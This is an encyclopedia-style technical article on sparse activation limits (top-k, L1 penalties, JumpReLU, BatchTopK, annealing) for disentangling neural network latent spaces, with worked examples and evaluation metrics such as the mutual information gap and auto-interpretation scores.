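# Limiting the number of active neurons to disentangle a neural network's latent space

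## What is limited, and what a disentangled latent space is

Limiting the number of active neurons is a machine learning technique that makes a neural network represent each input with only a few non-zero numbers. The hope is that each number will stand for one property of the input that a person could name, such as the size of an object in a picture. In an ordinary network, one property usually affects many numbers and one number usually reflects several properties, so nobody can tell what the network has encoded about an input by looking at the numbers one at a time.

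A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a list of numbers. The first list is the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. The network computes each number in the next list by taking a weighted sum of the numbers before it and passing the result through a simple function, often the ReLU, which turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the last list is close to the desired output, which may be the right label for an image, the next word of a text or a copy of the input. A *neuron* is one entry in a layer's list, and its *activation* is the number in that entry for a particular input. The neuron is active on that input if its activation is not zero.

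The layers between input and output are hidden layers. If a hidden layer has two neurons, each input corresponds to a point in a plane, whose coordinates are the two neurons' activations. If the layer has 500 neurons, each input corresponds to a point in 500 dimensions. The space containing these points is the layer's *latent space*, and each axis is the activation of one neuron. Some neurons go by other names. The "latent variables" of a generative model, which produces images or sounds from a short list of numbers, are neurons, and so are the elements of the code in a sparse autoencoder, a wide network with few active neurons that learns to reconstruct its input, often the activations of another network.

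### Width, neurons used and active count

"Few neurons" is an ambiguous phrase. Take a layer of eight neurons and pass four inputs through it:

| Input | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 | n5 | n6 | n7 | n8 | Active count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

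The *width* of this layer, its total number of neurons, is eight. Five of them are active on at least one of the four inputs, while n6, n7 and n8 stay at zero on all four. A neuron that is active on no input, or almost none, is called a *dead neuron*. The *active count*, also written k or L0, is the number of non-zero neurons on one input, which is two for each of the inputs here.

The designer fixes the width before training. Deleting the three dead neurons would reduce it to five without changing what the layer passes on. A *cap*, meaning any rule or penalty that keeps neurons silent, acts on either the number of neurons active for each input or the number ever used. If the active count is capped at two, the layer may still use all eight neurons, since different inputs can use different pairs, of which there are 28. Capping the number ever used at two is much stricter, because every input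 must then use the same pair. The choice of which neurons are active no longer carries information about the input, so only their values do.

In real networks the three quantities can differ by orders of magnitude. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 9b, a language model from Google. The larger autoencoders have a width of about 131,000 neurons and an average active count between 30 and 66, depending on which layer of Gemma they encode. On 10 million tokens of web text (a token is a word or a piece of one), 15% of the neurons were never active. On the Pile, a text collection closer to the autoencoders' training data, only 1% were never active. The number of neurons "ever used" therefore depends on both the network and the dataset, and a neuron that looks dead may become active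 on a kind of text that hasn't been tested.

### Factors, and two ideas of a clean neuron

A *factor* is a property that varies across the data and that a person could name, such as the size of an object, the direction of the light on a face, or the topic of a sentence. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists "sources", "factors of variation", "latent variables", "features" and "concepts" as different fields' names for much the same thing.

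A latent space is *disentangled* when different neurons encode different factors. The standard test data are artificial. The dSprites dataset, for example, consists of drawings of simple shapes in which a program set each shape's scale (6 values), rotation (40), and horizontal and vertical position (32 each). A disentangled code for these images would have one neuron that tracks only scale, another that tracks only rotation, and so on. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that the definition is open to debate and note that many researchers start from the related requirement that the neurons be statistically independent.

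Language model researchers more often ask about single neurons. A *monosemantic* neuron responds to one recognisable property, while a *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes polysemantic neurons as a main obstacle to understanding what networks compute. One suspected cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in the latent space.

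Monosemanticity and disentanglement are different properties. A neuron that is active only on loud noises is monosemantic, and it is inactive for most of a recording. But every dSprites image shows a shape of some scale, so in a disentangled code the neuron for scale has to vary over the entire dataset and can't be left inactive. The same is true of rotation and of horizontal and vertical position. A disentangled code for dSprites therefore needs at least four active neurons on every image, and a limit of two would rule it out. The same limit might suit a collection of sounds in which most sounds are missing from any one clip.

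A layer can also fail to be disentangled even when all its neurons are monosemantic. If six neurons replace the scale neuron, one for each scale and active only at that scale, each is easy to describe, but no single neuron represents scale any more. Cunningham and colleagues found something similar in a sparse autoencoder. One neuron is active almost only on apostrophes, but others also respond to them, one in contexts such as "I'll" and "they'll" and another in "don't" and "won't". Each neuron has a clear meaning, but none of them alone represents all apostrophes.

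Having few active neurons also does not amount to either property by definition. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) list sparsity and disentanglement as separate constraints that can make a model easier to understand. By "sparsity" they mostly mean that a model has few variables or rules. They value this for tabular data but think it largely irrelevant to photographs, where a classifier that used only a few pixels would not be informative. They list disentangling a network, even partially, without labels for the factors as one of ten open challenges for the field. Whether limiting the number of active neurons helps with this is an empirical question.

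### Origins in the study of vision

The idea that a good representation has few active neurons comes from neuroscience. Horace Barlow, a British vision researcher who had identified frog neurons that fire in response to particular visual stimuli, set out five "dogmas" in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) about how the firing of single neurons relates to what an animal perceives. The second dogma is that the sensory system is organised to represent a stimulus as completely as possible with the minimum number of active neurons. This limits the number of active neurons but not the width, so a brain may have a vast number of neurons as long as any one scene activates few of them. The goals of completeness and few active neurons conflict, since it is easy to keep neurons inactive if the representation doesn't have to be complete.

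In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned the two halves into an objective that a computer could minimise. They described a small patch of an image $I(x,y)$ as a sum of learned patterns $\phi_i(x,y)$, each multiplied by a coefficient $a_i$ that changes from image to image. The coefficients play the part of neurons. The quantity to minimise is

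$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty and $\sigma$ is a scaling constant. The function $S$ must penalize spread-out activity more than concentrated activity, as $S(x)=\log(1+x^2)$ does. With $\sigma=1$, the sum of $S$ over two coefficients of 1 is $2\log 2\approx 1.39$, while a single coefficient of $\sqrt2$, which has the same sum of squares, gives $\log 3\approx 1.10$. The penalty makes most coefficients small but doesn't strictly limit how many can be nonzero.

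Olshausen and Field trained 192 such units on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cut from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest. Nearly all the learned patterns looked like short pieces of edge or stripe. Each covered a small part of the patch, had a definite orientation and responded to detail at a particular scale. Physiologists had measured the same three properties in the simple cells of the mammalian primary visual cortex. Principal components analysis, which finds uncorrelated directions of greatest variance but does not require sparseness, gave patterns that extended over the whole patch, and most of them resembled no known cell. Training also raised the kurtosis of the activity, a measure of how sharply values pile up at zero with a few large exceptions, from 7.0 to 20. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

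A control experiment in the same paper is more informative about disentangling. Olshausen and Field built artificial images, each from a few components they had chosen, and the algorithm recovered those components even when they overlapped. However, the way they built these images guaranteed that the assumption of sparseness held. For the natural scenes, nobody had a list of true factors to compare with, and a piece of edge at one spot is very different from a property such as the size of an object.

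A year later, Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined codes that have more units than the input has effective dimensions but keep activity sparse. Other researchers took the method from images to language. Klindt and colleagues trace this work through word embeddings, the lists of numbers programs use to represent words, to today's sparse autoencoders. Several of these studies used a word intrusion task, in which people see the words that rank highest on one neuron, plus one outsider, and try to spot the outsider. In a 2012 study by Murphy and co-workers, people's precision rose from 46% on ordinary compressed embeddings to 92% on sparse ones. In a 2015 study by Faruqui and co-workers, accuracy rose from 57% to 71%. The size of the gain evidently depends on the embeddings and the baseline.

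### The mutual information gap

When the factors are known, a formula can replace the human judges. Chen and colleagues introduced one called the *mutual information gap*, or MIG. It is based on mutual information, which *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) describes as the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The formula for mutual information is $I(z;v)=H(v)-H(v\mid z)$, where the entropy $H(v)$ is the initial uncertainty about factor $v$ and $H(v\mid z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation of neuron $z$ is known. A factor with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits, and one with eight has 3 bits.

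For each factor, the MIG takes the neuron with the most information about it, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the entropy of the factor. Then it averages over all $F$ factors:

$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac1F\sum_{f=1}^{F}\frac{I(z_{\text{best}};v_f)-I(z_{\text{second}};v_f)}{H(v_f)}.$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that a layer of three neurons encodes shapes of four sizes at eight positions, and that the mutual information, in bits, comes out as follows:

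| Factor | Entropy | n1 | n2 | n3 | Gap divided by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | (1.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.8 |
| Position | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | (2.4 − 1.8) / 3 = 0.2 |

The MIG is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.5. Position lowers the score because n2 and n3 both encode it. Chen and colleagues intended this, arguing that if one neuron reliably models a factor, no other neuron needs to be informative about it. Removing n3 raises the gap for position to 2.4 / 3 = 0.8, which raises the MIG to 0.8, although n1 and n2 are unchanged. A cap on the number of neurons ever used can therefore raise the score merely by removing duplicates.

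The gap also penalizes rotated codes. If n1 encoded the sum of size and position and n2 encoded their difference, the two together would still determine both factors, but each neuron would carry a fair amount of information about both, so the gaps would be small.

A code with one neuron per size is a more awkward case for the formula. With four equally likely sizes, each of the four neurons provides about 0.81 of the 2 bits needed to specify the size. The best and second-best neurons are tied, so the gap is zero, the lowest possible score, and size contributes nothing to the MIG, even though a person would find these neurons easy to read.

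The MIG can also err in the opposite direction, by giving an entangled code a high score. *FAVAE* (2019), a paper on disentangling sequences, reports that the MIG can become large when a strong penalty drives all the information about the factors into a single neuron. For example, one neuron might take a different value for each of the 32 combinations of size and position, while the others carry no information. The MIG is then 1, its maximum, although the code doesn't separate size from position. *FAVAE* left such cases out of its results. Limiting the number of active neurons risks producing this case, so experiments that do so should report the number of neurons in use alongside the MIG.

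Scores from different papers should also be compared with care, because papers compute them differently. In many generative models, the activation on a given input is a random draw around a mean, and Chen and colleagues proposed the score for the drawn values. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses the means instead, and estimates the information by sorting the means for 10,000 data points into 20 bins. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) computes the score both ways and finds that the noise in the drawn values lowers it.

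### The auto-interpretation score

For ordinary text nobody has a list of factors, and the MIG is of no use. The usual substitute is the *auto-interpretation score*: how well a language model's description of a neuron predicts when that neuron is active. The method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who had GPT-4 describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) spells out a variant of the procedure:

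1. Run 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, through the network. Record the neuron's activation on every token and rescale it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show five of them to GPT-4 together with the activations, and ask for an explanation of when the neuron fires.
3. Give that explanation to a second model, GPT-3.5, with five other highly activating fragments and five random ones. Ask it to guess the activation on each token.
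4. Compute the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. This is the score.

A perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0, though bad luck or a misleading description can push the score below 0. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five neurons of one autoencoder as examples. Among them, "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, a description of words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. When OpenAI announced the original work, it said that the vast majority of its explanations of GPT-2's ordinary neurons scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had a score of at least 0.8.

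Guessing a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so later versions of the test give the second model an easier task. In detection, as Paulo and colleagues call it, the model reads whole passages and marks whether the neuron is active in each. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the highlighting is right. These scores have a different baseline, because Paulo and colleagues tested each neuron on 100 active and 100 inactive passages, so random guessing scores 0.5. Descriptions assigned at random scored 0.51, and an untrained autoencoder with random weights scored about 0.55. A trained autoencoder scored about 0.75, roughly halfway between chance and a perfect score.

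The same 0.75 would mean almost nothing on another test. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, reports accuracy on 14 passages per neuron: ten random ones, two with the highest activations and two drawn in proportion to activation. Because a sparse neuron is inactive on nearly all random text, a judge that always answers "inactive" gets about 10 of the 14 right, or 0.71, without reading the description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that such pipeline choices account for most of the variance in auto-interpretation scores. A difference between two networks' scores is therefore meaningful only if the same pipeline scored both.

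The scores partly agree with human judgment. Paulo and colleagues compared them with people's ratings of how well descriptions fitted passages of text, and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for the original token-by-token score and 0.59 for detection. But a score depends as much on the description as on the neuron. For a neuron in their study that responds to passages about food and leftovers, a description written from its strongest examples scored 0.89 in detection, while one written from a random sample of its examples missed the pattern and scored 0.54. For another neuron, which responds to buffers and words like "buff", the description from the random sample scored higher, at 0.93 against 0.74 for the one from the strongest examples. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) re-examined the GPT-4 descriptions that Bills and colleagues had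 published, and found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

A neuron's score therefore does not prove whether it is monosemantic or polysemantic. A monosemantic neuron can score low because the description is poor or, as OpenAI points out, because people may have no word for its concept, and a polysemantic neuron can score high if its description lists several things. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, the highest-scoring of the five neurons, at 0.57, responds to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some other nouns.

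## How the limit is imposed during training

Olshausen and Field's penalty encouraged sparse activity but did not fix the number of active neurons. A layer can fix that number by passing on only a set number of its largest activations. Other methods control a different quantity, such as how often each neuron is active across the dataset, and some only penalize activity.

### The top-k rule

A neuron's weighted sum, before a function such as the ReLU acts on it, is its *pre-activation*, written $z_i$ for neuron $i$. The *top-k* rule ranks the pre-activations on each input, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero:

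$$a_i=\begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a layer has six neurons with pre-activations (2.1, 0.3, −0.5, 1.7, 0.9, 0.1) and k is 2, the output is (2.1, 0, 0, 1.7, 0, 0). The first and fourth neurons keep their full values, and the next layer receives nothing from the other four.

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. If the fifth neuron's pre-activation rose from 0.9 to 0.95, it would still rank third and its output would still be zero. The error would not change, so the gradients for that neuron's weights are zero. On this input, only the weights of the first and fourth neurons change. The fifth neuron can still learn from inputs on which it ranks in the top two.

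The k largest pre-activations can include negative values, so Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, also apply a ReLU, which sets those values to zero. They found that this made no visible difference to training, because the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, ranks pre-activations by absolute value instead. With k = 4, this would keep −0.5 rather than 0.3 in the example, and applying a ReLU afterwards would leave three active neurons instead of four.

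The rule entered autoencoders through Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*. Their algorithm uses one weight matrix $W$ for both encoding and decoding, and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the pre-activations $z=W^\top x+b$ for an input $x$.
2. Keep the k largest and set the rest to zero, which gives the code $a$.
3. Reconstruct the input as $\hat x=Wa+b'$ and measure the squared error.
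4. Pass the gradient back through the k kept neurons only, and adjust the weights.

On images of handwritten digits, the learned patterns were local strokes when k was large. As k fell, each pattern had to account for more of the image and spread over a larger part of the digit. Makhzani and Frey judged by eye that the patterns at k = 10 were too global, since they no longer divided a digit into parts. A later demonstration in e2eml.school's *k-sparse layer for neural networks*, also judged by eye, trained a layer of 256 neurons on small patches of images from Mars. The learned patterns looked like static with all neurons active, but with nine active, many became clear shapes of varying orientation and scale.

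At test time, the designer can keep a different number of neurons from the k kept during training. Makhzani and Frey kept more, two or three times as many according to e2eml.school, which uses the same k throughout. Gao and colleagues varied the number in autoencoders trained on the activations of GPT-2 and GPT-4. Keeping slightly more than k reduced the reconstruction error further, but keeping many more increased it substantially. They call this a sort of overfitting to k. One would expect this if values below the cut never affected the error during training. They removed the problem by adding a second error term, computed with 4k neurons and given an eighth of the weight, but this made reconstruction at k slightly worse.

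### What an L1 penalty does to the same numbers

An *L1 penalty* adds the sum of the activations' absolute values to the error:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |a_i|.$$

To see its effect on one neuron, suppose that $z_i$ is the ideal value for reconstruction and that the other neurons do not interfere. Training then minimizes $\tfrac12(a_i-z_i)^2+s\,a_i$ over non-negative $a_i$, where $s$ is the strength of the penalty. The derivative, $a_i-z_i+s$, is zero at $a_i=z_i-s$, so the best value is $\max(z_i-s,\,0)$. With $s$ = 0.5, the example becomes:

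| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Active count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 2.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| L1 shrinkage of 0.5 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 3 |

The penalty leaves three neurons active, and all three values are too small by 0.5. More training would not correct this, because the smaller values give a lower total of error and penalty. For the first neuron, a value of 1.6 adds 0.125 in error and 0.8 in penalty, for a total of 0.925, while the accurate value of 2.1 adds no error but 1.05 in penalty. Silencing the fifth neuron would require shrinking the values by at least 0.9, which would reduce the other two to at most 1.2 and 0.8. On another input, the same shrinkage could leave one or five neurons active.

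Gao and colleagues looked for this bias in trained autoencoders by freezing the decoder and the choice of active neurons for each input, then searching for the activations that would give the best reconstruction. These were on average larger than the network's own activations in autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, but not in top-k autoencoders. Correcting the activations closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two methods, so the penalty must also have led to worse patterns or a worse choice of active neurons.

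A network trained with an L1 penalty could halve every activation and double the decoder's weights, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers usually prevent this by rescaling each neuron's decoder weights to length 1 after every training step.

### Limits on rates, thresholds and batches

Some older methods penalize a neuron's average activity over the dataset. Let $\rho$ be a target rate and $\hat\rho_j$ the mean activation of neuron $j$, with activations between 0 and 1. The penalty is

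$$\sum_j\left[\rho\ln\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_j}+(1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_j}\right].$$

Each term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Variational autoencoders use a different KL penalty, which applies to each input separately. The term is zero when the neuron's mean equals the target. With a target of 0.05, the term is about 0.09 for a neuron averaging 0.2. It also grows without limit as the mean approaches zero, so the penalty discourages dead neurons as well as overactive ones.

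*k-Sparse Autoencoders* points out that a target for each neuron's average activation does not guarantee a sparse code for any given input. For example, four neurons with a target of 0.25 can each meet it exactly over four inputs if they are all fully active on the same input and inactive on the other three.

*Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2015) replaced this encouragement with a rule that each neuron keeps only its largest activations in each training batch, up to a fixed share of the inputs. If the share is 5% and the batch contains 100 inputs, a neuron stays active on the five inputs where its activation is highest, or on fewer if it has fewer than five positive activations. The rule limits how often each neuron is active, but not how many neurons are active on a single input, which can range from none to all of them.

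Training can also learn the thresholds. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), each neuron has its own threshold $\theta_i$ and a function called JumpReLU, which leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero. The penalty is on the active count itself:

$$a_i=z_i\,H(z_i-\theta_i),\qquad \mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i H(z_i-\theta_i),$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. If every threshold is 1, the six pre-activations become (2.1, 0, 0, 1.7, 0, 0), with no shrinkage. The difficulty is that the active count changes in jumps. Raising the thresholds from 1 to 1.1 changes nothing in the example, so the true gradient is zero and training cannot tell which way to move them. *Jumping Ahead* substitutes an artificial gradient that is non-zero only when the pre-activation lies within a window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold. With $\varepsilon$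 = 0.4 the window runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and only the fifth neuron, at 0.9, affects its threshold on this input. The price is another setting to choose, since *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that $\varepsilon$ affects how faithful the approximate gradient is.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ affects the average number of active neurons but does not set it exactly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, adjusted the weight automatically during training to reach a target count. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) penalized the distance from a target of 256 active neurons while adding random noise to the pre-activations. In the two runs with the most noise, the count fell to 122 and 203, and in a run with less noise it exceeded the target by 30%. The top-k autoencoders in the same study met their target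 count by construction.

Top-k has the opposite weakness, because it spends the same number of neurons on a simple input as on a complicated one. Gao and colleagues thought this probably suboptimal and would have preferred to constrain the average. The rule in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does so by ranking all the activations in a batch together. For a batch of $B$ inputs, it keeps the $B\times k$ largest:

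$$a_i^{(b)}=\begin{cases} z_i^{(b)} & \text{if } z_i^{(b)} \text{ is among the } Bk \text{ largest in the batch}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a second input, with pre-activations (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.5), joins the first in a batch of two, and k is still 2. The four largest of the twelve numbers are 2.1, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.6, so the first input gets three active neurons and the second gets one, an average of 2 across the batch. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies the rule to a network that generates molecules and uses an automatic test to confirm that the batch average equals its k of 64.

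Under the batch rule, an input's code depends on the other inputs in the batch. To avoid this after training, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* switches to a fixed threshold, the smallest positive activation in a batch averaged over many batches. Each input then has the same code whatever else is in the batch, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains. The fixed threshold no longer guarantees an average of k active neurons per input, and the average may drift from k on unfamiliar data. On activations of the small language model Gemma 2 2B, the batch rule outperformed ordinary top-k at every k tested.

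### Annealing from dense to sparse

At the start of training the weights are random, and a strict top-k rule would select neurons largely by chance. *Annealing* starts with a dense layer, in which all neurons can be active, and introduces the limit gradually. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, blend the two kinds of layer:

$$a=\alpha f(z)+(1-\alpha)\,f(z)\odot \mathbf 1[z\ge\tau_k(z)].$$

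Here $f$ is a function such as the ReLU, and $\tau_k(z)$ is the k-th largest pre-activation. The bracket equals 1 for neurons whose pre-activation is at least that value and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ decreases linearly from 1 to 0, over the first 20% of training steps in the experiments.

For a neuron in the top k, the two terms add up to $f(z_i)$, so $\alpha$ affects only the others. Halfway through, at $\alpha$ = 0.5, the six pre-activations become (2.1, 0.15, 0, 1.7, 0.45, 0.05) if $f$ is the ReLU. Five neurons are still active, and the count falls to 2 only when $\alpha$ reaches zero. By then the network has gradually learned to rely less on the neurons it will lose. Those neurons also keep receiving a gradient, multiplied by $\alpha$, so they can still improve enough to enter the top k.

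Takahashi and colleagues reasoned that existing training recipes suit dense networks, and report that annealing greatly improved convergence. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* had lowered k itself, the number of active neurons, step by step from 100 to 15. However, e2eml.school tried a variation of this schedule on the Mars images and found that it did not work well.

### How neurons die, and how to revive them

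Under top-k, a neuron that never ranks in the top k on any input receives no gradient. Its weights stay the same while the active neurons improve, so it has little chance of ever entering the top k. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* describes how, when k is small, the algorithm assigns neurons to groups of training examples early in training, then strengthens those neurons without adjusting the others. An L1 penalty can also leave neurons inactive, because it pushes activations down, and a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is negative on every input receives no gradient.

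Limiting how many neurons are active at once can also unintentionally reduce how many are ever used, because some neurons die, meaning they stop activating on any input. In very wide autoencoders, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of neurons die when they took no precautions.

Their main remedy is an auxiliary loss, which trains dead neurons on whatever the living ones fail to reconstruct. During training they flag a neuron as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. The error left by the ordinary reconstruction is $e=x-\hat x$. The dead neurons with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, produce their own reconstruction $\hat e$ of that error, and the total loss becomes

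$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\tfrac1{32}\lVert e-\hat e\rVert_2^2.$$

The extra term gives these neurons a gradient again and adds about 10% to the computation. Gao and colleagues also initialize each neuron's encoder weights parallel to its decoder weights, so that from the first step the neuron responds to the same pattern that it adds to the reconstruction. In their tests, these two measures together accounted for most of the reduction in dead neurons.

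A blunter method is to re-initialise dead neurons by giving them new weights. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* does this every 10 passes through the data, starting at the twentieth, for neurons that were inactive throughout the previous pass. It replaces at most 2% of the neurons each time, or about 20 out of 1,024.

Raising a neuron's bias, the constant in its weighted sum, raises its pre-activation on every input. In the example, adding 0.9 to the fifth neuron's bias would bring its pre-activation to 1.8, enough to displace the fourth neuron at 1.7 and receive a gradient. But the neuron would also become active on inputs it does not fit, displacing neurons that do. Another option is to keep the ranking unchanged and make rarely active neurons learn faster. e2eml.school multiplies a neuron's gradient by a factor that starts at 1 and rises towards 10 while the neuron is inactive,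 reaching about 6.7 after 100 steps. This speeds up the learning of rare patterns but does not help a neuron that never enters the top k, whose gradient stays at zero when multiplied.

Tightening the limit gradually keeps some neurons from dying, since most then learn something before the limit becomes strict. Lowering k from 100 to 15 served this purpose. With an L1 penalty, the equivalent is to increase $\lambda$ from zero. *SynthSAEBench* does this over the first third of training, and Gao and colleagues did it over the first 5% in their L1 comparisons on GPT-4.

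### How activity spreads among the top k

Even an exact cap doesn't control how activity is divided among the active neurons. With k = 2, activations of (2.1, 1.7) and (2.6, 0.4) both satisfy the cap, although the second pair is much closer to using a single neuron. One measure of this difference is the effective number of active neurons, which is the square of the sum of the activations divided by the sum of their squares. It is 1.98 for the first pair and 1.30 for the second.

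Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, argue that top-k training gives activations no push towards being selective or concentrated beyond what reconstruction requires. They add one of two penalties to the top-k loss. Both act on $r_i=\max(z_i,0)$, the activations before the ranking, and both cover only the set $A$ of neurons that enter the top k for at least one input in the batch. For a single input, the penalties are

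$$R_{\text{off}}=\sum_{i\in A}(r_i-a_i),\qquad R_{\text{ratio}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in A} r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\in A} r_i^2}}.$$

The off-support penalty, $R_{\text{off}}$, adds up the activations that the top-k rule discards. In the six-neuron example it is 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.3, assuming that $A$ contains all six. This penalty pushes a neuron towards zero on inputs where it is outside the top k and leaves the top-k values almost unchanged. The ratio penalty, $R_{\text{ratio}}$, reduces the spread within the top k by concentrating activity in the highest-ranking neurons. It is the square root of the effective number, computed before the ranking. Because the ratio stays the same when all the activations shrink together, it avoids the bias of an ordinary L1 penalty.

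Jacquier and colleagues tested both on autoencoders with a width of 8,192, trained on the outputs of three image networks. They scored each neuron's monosemanticity by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, giving more weight to strong activations. The mean scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, were:

| Image network | Top-k, k = 64 | With off-support penalty, k = 64 | With ratio penalty, k = 64 | Top-k, k = 32 |
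|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 | 0.498 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.575 | 0.586 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 | 0.346 |

The last column helps to judge the size of the gains. For CLIP and SigLIP2, the off-support penalty raised the score more than halving k did, and without reducing accuracy. Halving k for CLIP lowered the share of variance the autoencoder reconstructed from 82% to 78%. For the supervised network, halving k had the larger effect. The ratio penalty helped less, and made almost no difference for SigLIP2.

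A weakness of the score is that its measure of similarity comes from the image network being interpreted. Jacquier and colleagues therefore checked the result against ImageNet's labels. For each neuron, they computed what share of the images that activate it belong to the most common class among them. For the supervised network at k = 32, the average share rose from 24% to 38% with the off-support penalty and to 31% with the ratio penalty.

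Restricting the penalties to the set $A$ was essential. A neuron outside it gets no gradient from the reconstruction, so nothing would oppose a penalty pushing it towards zero. When Jacquier and colleagues applied the off-support penalty to all neurons, the number of dead neurons in a CLIP autoencoder at k = 32 rose from 40 to 2,514 on Open Images, a second photograph collection. With the restriction, the ratio penalty still tended to increase the number of dead neurons somewhat, while the off-support penalty tended to reduce it.

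The ratio penalty helped most when k was changed after training. Keeping fewer neurons than in training damaged the reconstruction less than with plain top-k, and a simple classifier needed far fewer neurons to recognise an image's class. The classifier's best accuracy was the same with either penalty or none, about 82% for CLIP at k = 64. Keeping more neurons than in training raised the error of plain top-k, as Gao and colleagues had found, but hardly affected autoencoders trained with either penalty.

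## Why few active neurons might separate the factors

A model can fit its data perfectly without having a disentangled latent space. Suppose a generative model of simple drawings has two neurons, one for the size $s$ of a shape and one for its position $p$. To produce a new drawing, the model draws both activations from a fixed distribution called the *prior*, here a standard normal distribution for each neuron. Now replace the two neurons with

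$$z_1=\frac{s+p}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=\frac{p-s}{\sqrt2}.$$

In a scatter plot of $s$ against $p$, the points form a round cloud, and the new axes are the old ones rotated by 45 degrees. A round cloud looks the same after any rotation, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ are also independent and normally distributed. The next layer can recover the size as $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ and the position as $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ just by adjusting its weights. Both models produce the same drawings with the same probabilities, so no measure of fit can distinguish them. But in the second model the two neurons are equally informative about size, and also about position, so its MIG is zero.

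Without a prior there is even more freedom. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, describe the linear case, where a network explains a table of data $Y$ as a set of patterns $A$ multiplied by activations $S$. For any invertible matrix $B$,

$$Y=AS=(AB)(B^{-1}S),$$

so stretched and skewed axes fit just as well as rotated ones.

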